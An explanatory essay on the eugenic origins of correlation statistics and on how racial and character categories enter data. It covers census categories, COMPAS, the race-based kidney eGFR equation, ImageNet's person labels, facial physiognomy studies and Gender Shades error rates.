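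In 1952, UNESCO printed Fisher's objection to its statement on race, the hardest document for his defenders to explain. Fisher held that human groups differ profoundly in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he thought about class and never about race. But he was also a friend of Mahalanobis and often visited his institute in Calcutta. None of this affects whether *S*⁻¹*d* separates two species of iris, and Indian and British statisticians with very different politics used the same formula.

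### Chun's argument

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, one of Apprich's co-authors, made the fullest case that the history matters in *Discriminating Data* (2021). Reduced to its steps, the argument about correlation is roughly this:

1. Galton and Pearson developed correlation for eugenics.
2. Prediction by correlation projects the past onto the future.
3. Systems built on correlation therefore tend to preserve past orderings of people.

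The claim about eugenics is largely right about motive. Galton wanted to understand human heredity in order to improve the human stock, and Pearson said much the same of his own work. In a 1903 lecture, Pearson argued that intelligence is bred and schooling can only foster it, so the one remedy for Britain's lack of able people was to "alter the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". But the claim is too strong as a complete account of where correlation came from. It leaves out Bertillon's measurements of criminals and the shrimps that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon was measuring at Plymouth by 1889, which gave some of the earliest correlation coefficients after Galton's. Eugenics and race science were also not quite the same enterprise. Clever found barely any sign that anyone put the racial research of Pearson's laboratory to practical eugenic use.

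The claim about the future needs more care, because a correlation has no direction in time. Galton's 0.8 relates arm and height measurements taken on the same visit, and Barnard used a discriminant to find what was changing in Egyptian skulls. The past matters when someone predicts from a correlation and assumes that the old relation will hold. Chun makes a better point about how engineers check such predictions. They usually hold back some of the old records and see whether the model can reproduce them. If the records reflect discrimination, a model can pass the test by discriminating, as the rule for North and South graduates did.

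That is a real danger, but it comes from testing against bad records, and any method tested that way would share it. The judgments of a manager who learned the firm's habits by watching would also match the reviews. Weather forecasters check their models against held-back records too, and no one objects, because temperature readings aren't biased against particular towns.

The archives of University College cannot show whether systems built on correlation tend to preserve past orderings today. Nearly every statistical system uses correlation in some form, including the automated underwriting that did well in the 2002 lending study, so correlation alone cannot explain why some systems are good and others bad. To judge a particular system, one would have to examine the records it learned from and what happened to people before and after its introduction.

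Chun's *Discriminating Data* suggests treating discriminatory predictions the way people treat climate change models, as warnings about a future to avoid. Chun therefore does not hold that prediction can only repeat the past. The suggestion seems sensible, but it weakens the inference that methods based on correlation preserve the existing order, since the same forecast can be a reason to leave things as they are or to change them.

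### The genetic fallacy and the replies to it

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim or a tool by its origins. In a passage that Mahalanobis reprinted, Pearson recommended the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, partly as a test of the "efficiency" of races. By this he meant their stability together with their "capacity to play a part in the history of civilisation". Laboratories now use the coefficient every day to check their instruments, and it would be absurd to distrust a blood test because of Pearson's purpose. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported a statistical association between smoking and lung cancer, which began one of the great successes of public health. Ironically, Fisher spent his last years insisting that the association might not be causal.

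Defenders can add that the methods undermined many racial claims. Pearson's group tested the old belief that clever people have large heads, using students, schoolchildren, 35 anatomists and 25 of the teaching staff of University College, and found no close relation between head size and intelligence. Pearson's own skull capacity ranked eighteenth among the 25. The group also measured the preserved head of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose capacity of 1,475 cubic centimetres was just under the English average of 1,477. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) reported no appreciable correlation between intelligence and body size either. In 1920, Pearson told anthropologists that an absolutely pure race "defies definition".

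Mahalanobis was equally critical of the data, concluding in 1927 that more than 70 or 80 per cent of what leading anthropologists had collected was probably useless for comparison because they had not measured in the same way. Risley's tables contained many errors, such as 47.9 printed for 49.7, and Mahalanobis began rechecking some 59,000 measurements and 47,000 indices. Fisher (1936), in *"The Coefficient of Racial Likeness" and the Future of Craniometry*, told anthropologists that a higher coefficient of racial likeness did not mean a greater difference between races. The Harvard anthropologist Carl Seltzer complained a year later that, by this measure, two groups of English skulls were no closer to each other than English skulls were to Chinese ones.

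But this self-correction had a limit. Clever argues that the biometricians never questioned race itself, even when one of them, Geoffrey Morant, turned their methods against Nazi race theory. An episode from 1937 supports her. Frank Cleaver, who worked with Pearson's methods, compared collections of jawbones and found no significant difference in 6 of 136 pairs. Because he expected the collections to represent quite distinct races, he concluded that the coefficient was inefficient for jawbones, when he might have concluded that these groups did not differ in their jaws.

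The most promising reply to the charge of a genetic fallacy is that a method's origins may explain habits that outlive their reasons, even though they do not make its formula false. One such habit is taking the classes as given. Yet it is hard to show that eugenics is responsible for it. The task Fisher's formula performs requires labelled groups, whether they are races or irises, so a botanist who had invented it first would have needed them too. Race science may have contributed a willingness to use human groups as the classes without much argument.

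Critics also mention institutions' habit of predicting how people will turn out instead of helping them do better. This does not quite describe eugenicists, who wanted to intervene, but did so by selection. Pearson thought environment had little effect, so he proposed changing who had children and expected little from changing schools. A firm that ranks applicants and never considers training the ones it rejects makes a similar choice. But employers were choosing among applicants long before anyone calculated a correlation, so the similarity does not show that the practice came from eugenics.

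Showing that a practice descends from an earlier one requires evidence that particular people or institutions passed it on, and such evidence sometimes exists. Clever prints a diagram of facial measurements from a 1923 handbook of anthropometry next to one from *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset that IBM researchers released in 2019. The likeness is uncomfortable, but IBM presented the dataset as a way to make face recognition fairer to people whom earlier systems had served badly. One would have to test the systems trained on it to find out whether it helped or harmed them.

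## Racial categories as data

When Annandale selected his Anglo-Indians in Calcutta, he relied mainly on what the men said about their families, and he recorded this. Modern datasets often have a column headed "race" with no note of how the entries were obtained. Each entry was chosen by the person it describes or by an official, even though it looks like a measurement.

The best-known audit of a criminal risk score relied on race data from a sheriff's office. In 2016, ProPublica reporters compared the scores that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, had given to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and started a continuing dispute about fairness. COMPAS did not take race as an input, so the reporters got each defendant's race from the county sheriff's office. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) points out that the debate largely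 ignored how the office had produced its entries, 343 of which were "Other". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, report asking Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, how the office had produced them, and he did not know.

American police forces record race in different ways. Some ask the defendant, some copy state records and some leave it to an officer's judgement, so one person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction. The 343 people recorded as "Other" can't have directly distorted a comparison between Black and white defendants, since they were in neither group, but the same unknown procedure produced all the other entries.

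### The changing census

The sheriff's categories nearly matched those of the US census, which have changed repeatedly. The first census, in 1790, counted free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. The Constitution used the distinction between free and enslaved people to allot seats in Congress, counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person, and a 1790 law opened naturalisation only to a "free white person".

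Later censuses divided people of African descent by their fraction of Black ancestry. "Mulatto", for people of mixed descent, appeared from 1850, and in 1890 the census added "quadroon" for one-quarter and "octoroon" for one-eighth. The 1900 census dropped all three terms. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920 and disappeared in 1930, when the census adopted the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person "Negro". Someone born in 1885 with one Black grandparent could therefore be recorded as a quadroon in 1890, a Negro in 1900, a mulatto in 1910 and 1920, and a Negro again in 1930.

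The courts had similar trouble defining "white". In 1922, the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". In 1923, it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab whom anthropologists of the day classed as Caucasian, on the ground that Caucasian did not mean white. The dispute was over which classes to use, so measuring either man more carefully would not have settled it. Congress removed the racial bar on naturalisation in 1952.

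Until 1960, census-takers usually decided which race to record. That year's census began asking people to identify themselves, which changed what the race column measured even where the category names stayed the same. In 1977, a federal directive set five groups for government statistics: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. Companies and schools copied the list. A 1997 revision separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians, made "Hispanic" an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race, as the census did from 2000. In 2024, the government announced a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the earlier rules had counted as white.

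Other countries divide people differently. A long-running health study in Amsterdam sorts its participants into Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan groups, which reflect Dutch colonial history and later migration. Under the 1997 American rules, the Dutch, Turkish and Moroccan participants would normally all have counted as white, and the Ghanaians and African Surinamese as Black. Benthall and Haynes give the example of a person of European ancestry from Latin America who becomes classified as Hispanic after moving to the United States.

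### Ascription and rank

Benthall and Haynes conclude from this history that race is ascribed and that racial categories are ranked. Race is not an inherent property of a person, but is assigned by other people and institutions using looks, ancestry and social class. Researchers on fair machine learning usually write a protected attribute as *A*, with *A* = 0 for one group and *A* = 1 for the other. A common definition of fairness requires a classifier to pass the same share of each group, so swapping the 0s and 1s makes no difference. The one-drop rule was not symmetrical, because it classified a person with one Black ancestor as Black even if all their other ancestors were white.

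They describe a cycle that maintains the ranking. Institutions assign people to races, and people of different races end up in different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. Their unequal opportunities lead to unequal outcomes, which then seem to confirm that the races were different to begin with. A program trained on these outcomes can become part of this cycle without ever receiving race as an input.

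The historical case for ascription is very strong. The claim about rank also seems right, but is less useful for predicting what a particular dataset will show. Benthall and Haynes cite research by Raj Chetty and colleagues on children who lived on the same block, attended the same school, and had families with comparable incomes, education and wealth. Black children were still less likely to rise above their parents' position and more likely to fall below it. The whole difference came from the boys, which no one would have expected from a single ranking of Black below white.

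Benthall and Haynes also think racial bias is "far more likely" to come from human judgements in producing and interpreting data than from the algorithm. This resembles the case of the North and South graduates, where the fault was in the managers' reviews. Their claim is plausible, but they offer no count of cases to support it.

### Several variables under one heading

Hanna and colleagues take the argument in a more practical direction. Adapting a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth, they treat race as several variables that can disagree for the same person:

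| Variable | Usual way to record it | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement, from appearance alone or after a conversation | Discrimination, segregation |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
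| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, including within one racial group |

Roth's scheme also includes ancestry. Hanna and colleagues deliberately omit it because geneticists object to using race to describe genetic ancestry. Ancestry still influences which box people tick, and US census definitions refer to it.

The choice of variable can change the size of a disparity. Suppose that, of 1,000 job applicants, 200 describe themselves as Black and 800 as white. Recruiters go by appearance. They take 160 of the 200 to be Black, and also 40 of the 800. They interview 20% of the people they take to be Black and 40% of the people they take to be white:

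| Race according to | Black applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 20 points |
| Applicants | 48 of 200 (24%) | 312 of 800 (39%) | 15 points |

These are the same 360 interviews. Recruiters saw 80% of the self-described Black applicants as Black, and 5% of the self-described white ones, so sorting applicants by self-description shrinks the gap from 20 to 20 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 15. An auditor who has only the application forms would miss a quarter of the discrimination. If the disadvantage had instead come through family, for example through the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up, an auditor working from photographs could miss part of it.

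The disagreements in this example had nothing to do with an applicant's qualifications, so they could only make the gap look smaller. Disagreements that depend on the outcome can make it look larger. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that people's recorded race sometimes changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, though critics attribute this to measurement error. If 20 of 100 Black people and 90 of 900 white people go to prison, the Black rate is twice the white rate. If nine of the 90 white prisoners are later recorded as Black, the rates become 29 of 109 and 81 of 891, or about 27% and 9%, and the ratio rises to nearly three to one even though nobody was treated differently.

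### A kidney equation with race in it

For years, American doctors used an equation that multiplied a patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The equation estimated the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Muscle produces creatinine, so its level also depends on how much muscle a person has.

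The equation in general use from 2009 came from a regression on 8,254 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it was

eGFR = 141 × (*S*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black,

where *S* is the creatinine level and the "e" stands for "estimated". The justification for the last factor was statistical. At the same measured GFR, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average, so an equation that ignored this would have made their kidneys look worse than they were.

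The regression produced the multiplier of 1.159, but someone chose "Black" and "non-Black" as the two possible values for race. The equation had no value for a patient with one Black parent, and it applied the same multiplier to a Black American and a recent immigrant from Ghana. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), laboratories typically printed two results, one for patients who identified as Black and one for everyone else.

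The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the equation gives 17.9 if he is not Black, which lets his waiting time begin, but 20.7 if he is Black, which does not. A Black patient's figure before the multiplier would have to fall to about 17.3 (20/1.159) before he qualified. If that figure were falling by three units a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would take about 11 months.

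### The dispute over removing it

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the argument as a "duel over accuracy". Some specialists saw removing the race variable as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others thought the binary variable itself lacked scientific merit because it took no account of social circumstances or genetic ancestry.

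The researchers behind the equation compared several versions on 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in the usual units of GFR:

| Version | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New creatinine equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
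| New equation with creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Both sides could find support here. The old equation overestimated the kidney function of Black participants, although this error vanished when the researchers allowed for differences in how studies had measured GFR. But the errors for the two groups were 3.2 units apart under the old equation and about 7.6 apart under the new creatinine one, so by this measure, anyone who wants equal errors across races should prefer the old equation. The new equation does better on another measure. It put 87% of estimates for both groups within 30% of the true value, while the old one did so for 85% of Black participants and 90% of others.

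The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, while underestimating it can lead to a diagnosis of kidney disease in a healthy person. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* lists other possible harms of underestimation, including losing eligibility to donate a kidney or access to scans that use certain drugs. As with the hiring threshold, how to weigh these mistakes can't be determined from the creatinine readings. One feared harm looks small so far. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports a minimal effect on diabetes drug dosing, using records of 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

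The best answer to the opponents is in the last row of the table, where adding cystatin C reduces the gap in errors to 3.0 without using race. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys filter, and its level differs less between the two groups at the same GFR. The race term was apparently a proxy for something that a second blood test largely captures. In September 2021, the task force recommended the new creatinine equation and wider use of cystatin C tests.

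### What happened afterwards

Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* summarises a study of more than 547,000 adults who had creatinine tests between 2019 and 2023. Stanford's hospitals stopped using the race-adjusted equation in December 2021, but referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change for Black patients or for anyone else. This supports the opponents of the change who had said that a new formula would not remove disparities in kidney disease.

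For transplants, however, the national transplant network required race-free estimates of kidney function from July 2022. In January 2023 it ordered hospitals to correct the records of Black patients who were already waiting. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, if an old test put a patient above 20 with the race term but at or below 20 without it, the hospital backdated the patient's waiting time to that test. More than 21,000 people received a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

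A study of over 180,000 transplant candidates, published in March 2026, found that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 Black candidates. Other candidates did not become less likely to get a kidney. In *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, Oza (2026) reports that Rohan Khazanchi, one of the study's authors, cautioned that this may be because more kidneys became available in those years. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. Khazanchi also worries that patients who fall ill suddenly or rarely see a doctor may have no old test results to correct.

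The two findings are compatible. Doctors weigh many things when they refer a patient, but the waiting list used a fixed rule to turn the equation's output into a date. A change to the equation should matter most where such a rule applies. Most of the measured benefit came from backdating, which required hospitals to know which of their patients were Black.

Similar changes are spreading, though slowly. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) describes how the transplant network removed the donor's race from its index of kidney quality in October 2024. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of medical specialties are abandoning race-based tools, but Oza counts dozens still in use. The old equations also still appear in AI systems. *Surrogate modeling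 for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models often answered with a race-based formula when asked how to estimate GFR.

In Amsterdam, the new equation lowered kidney function estimates for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants and slightly raised them for the other four groups. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that hardly anyone's diagnosis changed. How much the same formula matters can therefore vary widely between countries' institutions.

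### Finer categories, and methods that don't transfer

One response to the crudeness of "Black" and "white" is to use more categories. FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs that Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo released in 2019, has seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Most earlier collections consisted largely of white faces, and Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted a more even balance. Such a collection is useful for checking whether a program works equally well on people who look different from one another.

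Paid online workers chose FairFace's race labels by looking at the pictures, and nobody asked the people in them. In Hanna and colleagues' terms, the labels record observed race based on appearance, one of several variables in their table. "Latino" is an especially odd fit, since the 1997 federal standard says that Hispanic people can be of any race. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) uses the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. A program that claimed to find a person's racial identity in a photograph would be a good example. FairFace would be one only if its users treated the workers' judgments of appearance as racial identity.

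Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects to researchers developing a method for one kind of discrimination and applying it unchanged to another. One widely used test of language models started from 16 stereotypes, including "Women should not be in the STEM fields", and combined each with every group on its list. This produced the sentence "Asians should not be in the STEM fields". No such stereotype exists, and if anything the common one is the reverse, so a model's response to that sentence reveals little about prejudice against Asians.

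Wang finds that sorting Americans into Black and white leaves out about 11% of them, and sorting them into men and women leaves out 1–2%. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be an informative remedy, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman contradicts what "non-binary" means. Audits can also leave people out, since New York City lets auditors of hiring software exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the national population and 22% of Alaska's, so whether an audit covers them may depend on where the applicants live.

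Some experiments support Wang's view. In studies of hate speech detection, methods designed for a particular target group did better than generic ones. A comparison of 19 techniques for handling differences between training data and new data also gave inconsistent results across attributes, so a technique that worked for race did not necessarily work for gender. Wang still accepts that groups can share some methods. Measures of wage gaps work for race and sex, and extending them to disability could bring attention to a neglected problem. Wang makes the modest and reasonable demand that researchers justify applying a method developed for one group to another.

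### Measuring disadvantage with an imprecise category

Someone could accept all of this history and still argue that race is indispensable as a variable. Employers, landlords and police officers treat people differently by race, however the category arose. The effects are real even though people made the category up, and nobody could detect them without recording race in the data. Hanna and colleagues largely agree. They resist Benthall and Haynes's proposal to use race-like groups inferred from patterns of segregation, partly because people act on race itself.

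The evidence favours the objection. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Junia Howell and Michael Emerson, who compared five ways of recording race in the United States. The results differed somewhat, but a five-category question about self-identified race accounted for more of the inequality in income, housing and health than the other methods did. In the recruitment example, the less suitable variable still revealed 15 of the 20 points. Imprecise labels tend to hide part of a disparity, unless the errors depend on the outcome, as they may in prison records.

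Benthall and Haynes reply that every use of racial categories, even a well-meant one, helps to entrench them. This may be true, but it is difficult to test, and the harm from leaving race out of the data is easier to see. ProPublica could not have compared COMPAS scores by race without the sheriff's records, and hospitals could not have corrected the waiting list without knowing who had received the multiplier.

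None of this justifies the multiplier. In the kidney equation, race was a proxy for whatever makes creatinine levels differ between people with equally healthy kidneys, and a better blood test could largely replace it. When a recruiter turns someone away for looking Black, no better measurement could replace the racial one, because the recruiter's perception caused the harm. An auditor needs to know whether the race column records that perception or something else. To make this easy to check, Benthall and Haynes suggest storing with each entry who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances.

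## Gender and character as labels on pictures of people

The workers who labeled race in FairFace looked at each photograph and chose from seven categories. Other collections label pictures of people in much the same way, using thousands of categories such as "philanthropist", "kleptomaniac" and "loser". A program trained on such labels will apply them to new faces, even if a face can't show whether a person steals or gives to charity.

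### How ImageNet labelled people

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, is probably the best-documented example. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, an English dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team sent the name of each concept to several image search engines. Only about 10% of the results were correct. More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then sorted through some 160 million candidate pictures. They took one concept at a time and clicked on the pictures that contained it. A picture entered the collection if enough workers agreed.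 A neural network trained on ImageNet learns to reproduce the labels that the workers accepted.

The workers only had to accept or reject a word that the search had already paired with a picture, rather than say for themselves what the picture showed. Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer yes to such questions.

The method worked very well for objects. In 2012, a neural network won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin, which did much to start the current boom in AI. Only three of the contest's 1,000 categories were kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). But the full collection had 2,832 categories of people, because WordNet has nouns for people as well as for objects. In 2009, ImageNet's makers deleted concepts whose dictionary definitions contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but many insults had no such warning and stayed in.

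The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen made these categories famous in September 2019. In *Excavating AI*, they describe a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". They also launched ImageNet Roulette, an online program that was trained only on the person categories and applied them to any photograph a visitor uploaded.

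In their essay, Crawford and Paglen find political choices at three levels. The first is the tree of categories, which placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist". The second is the choice of individual categories. Using "debtor" as a category, for example, presupposes that debt is visible. The third is the labeling of each picture, where somebody decided that a particular person was a debtor. Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting offensive words or balancing the skin tones cannot repair such a collection, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to build one.

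This conclusion seems too sweeping for labels like "apple" and "tennis player". A classifier only needs some regularity in the pictures it receives, although Crawford and Paglen also write that the method assumes each concept has an essence that shows in pictures. That regularity can come from a search engine rather than from the concept. For example, searches for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

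The maintainers had started their own review a year before the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students marked a category unsafe if its word was offensive in any context or was "sensitive", as with "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Paid workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining word, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only words with an average rating of at least 4. "Hobbyist" scored 1.2 and "cashier" scored 4.2.

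| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test was rough. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, though nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. The maintainers acknowledge that a "safe" word is not necessarily one that anyone can or should infer from a picture.

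They also trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, using 700 pictures from each. On new pictures it was right 63.8% of the time for categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% of the time for the others, compared with 0.7% for guessing. It recognised "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) with 89% accuracy, because many of the pictures were of old artefacts. A program can therefore learn to match a collection's labels accurately even when the quality a label names can't be seen.

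ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 rejected categories from its official download, although the collection shrank by 2,674. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that "friend" and "stranger" were still there, although both depend on who is looking. The category "rapper" contained only Black men, and 25,593 pictures from deleted categories remained under other labels. They also checked 65 publicly available models trained on the large version of ImageNet. Twenty dated from after the clean-up, but only one of the 65 had used the cleaned collection.

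It is hard to say how much harm the old labels did. Engineers usually take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and retrain it for another task, so the finished product can't apply old labels such as "loser". But its earlier layers may still have learned something from separating people labeled "loser" from other people. Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge that they cannot tell how far the categories spread into commercial systems.

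### Can faces reveal character?

Some researchers maintain that faces reveal character, an ancient idea called physiognomy. In the nineteenth century, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso taught that born criminals had recognisable features, and Galton made composite portraits of criminals. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) lists recent papers that claim to detect criminality, sexual orientation, personality or political views from photographs, and argues that machine learning has made physiognomy look modern.

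A prediction can succeed without a causal theory. Spots, for example, are a good sign of measles although they don't cause it. Sublime's main charge, that these researchers mistake correlation for causation, is therefore not quite the right objection. It is more important to ask which features of the photographs carry the information, and whether that information would remain if all the pictures were taken the same way.

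In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The pictures of 730 criminals came from the police and the others from the web. Their best network classified almost 90% correctly. Critics noticed that in the published examples the non-criminals wore white collars, and Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the clothes before training. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, had a better explanation, which was that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly. A smile changes the facial measurements that Wu and Zhang had found most predictive, such as the curve of the upper lip. A man may well choose a pleasant picture for his employer's website, but the police have no reason to choose one.

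Wu and Zhang also said that they had never proposed using the program in law enforcement, and supported this with a calculation. If the program flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other people, and 0.36% of the population are criminals, then among 100,000 people it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 4.4% of the people it flagged would be criminals. This is a good argument against using such a program, but it doesn't show that the program detects criminality.

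The best-known study of predicting sexual orientation from faces, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, used photographs from a dating website. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their program picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. Choosing between two such pictures is easier than finding gay men in a crowd, where most people are straight. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might influence both face shape and orientation, though they accepted that grooming played a part. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell then surveyed Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up and beards, and in the angle from which they took selfies. John Leuner later replicated the study and found that even heavily blurred pictures were enough to predict orientation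 better than chance. Blurring removes the fine shape of a face but leaves its overall colour and brightness, so those predictions probably relied little on bone structure.

A 2020 study compared photographs uploaded by about 12,000 volunteers with their answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged about 0.24. At that strength, a program choosing which of two people is more conscientious or outgoing would be right about 58% of the time.

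Kosinski defends this research by saying that he wanted to warn the public about a threat to privacy that already existed, since companies and governments had the same tools. He has also tried to remove the confounds. In 2024, he and two colleagues reported on 591 people they had photographed under standard conditions, with neutral expressions, hair tied back and no make-up or jewellery. The program's estimates of the participants' political orientation still correlated with their self-reported views (r = 0.22) after allowing for age, sex and ethnicity.

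This correlation is the defenders' best evidence, and it makes it hard to claim that faces contain no information about such traits. But it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in political orientation. It also doesn't show that character shapes the face, because diet, sleep, work, money and the way other people treat someone who looks a certain way also affect how a face looks. An employer who rejected applicants on this basis would be wrong about individuals nearly as often as someone tossing a coin. Sublime mentions that companies such as Faception have nevertheless sold products of this kind.

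### Who gets misclassified

Guessing gender from photographs is harder to criticize than guessing criminality, because the programs agree with human observers most of the time. Early criticism therefore focused on the people the programs misclassified. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that two standard collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other. A program could do badly on darker-skinned faces and still get a high average score on such a collection.

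They assembled a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. To avoid racial categories, which vary from country to country, they used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification that dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun. They counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Then they submitted the portraits to three commercial programs that returned "male" or "female". The error rates were:

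| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have hidden how high the error rates were for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested updated versions of the programs, the error rate for this group had fallen to about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Publicity and better training had reduced the gap within about a year.

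Good training seems to matter more than special techniques for fairness. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared a range of such techniques on seven image collections, mostly of faces and skin conditions. Most did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully tuned settings. Training on altered copies of the pictures, called data augmentation, usually improved both accuracy and equality between groups. Larger models were not reliably fairer.

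The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official tests of face software. It distinguishes face analysis, which estimates something about a person in a picture, from face recognition, which determines who the person is. NIST's report on gender classification dates from 2015, so the newest official figures for face analysis concern age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the May 2026 results, average errors and the gaps between groups were both falling among the newest programs. In one test, which imitates a shop that asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25, the best program mistook 1.7% of underage customers for 25 or older.

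In face recognition, the main worry is a false match, in which the program mistakes two people for the same person. NIST's 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. With many programs, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some programs from Asian companies had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training pictures were partly responsible. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose main table dates from March 2025, still reports that false match rates differ by age, sex and race. NIST attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces and finds them even in perfect photographs. To compare rates, it sets each program's threshold to allow 3 false matches in 100,000 overall, then looks at pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

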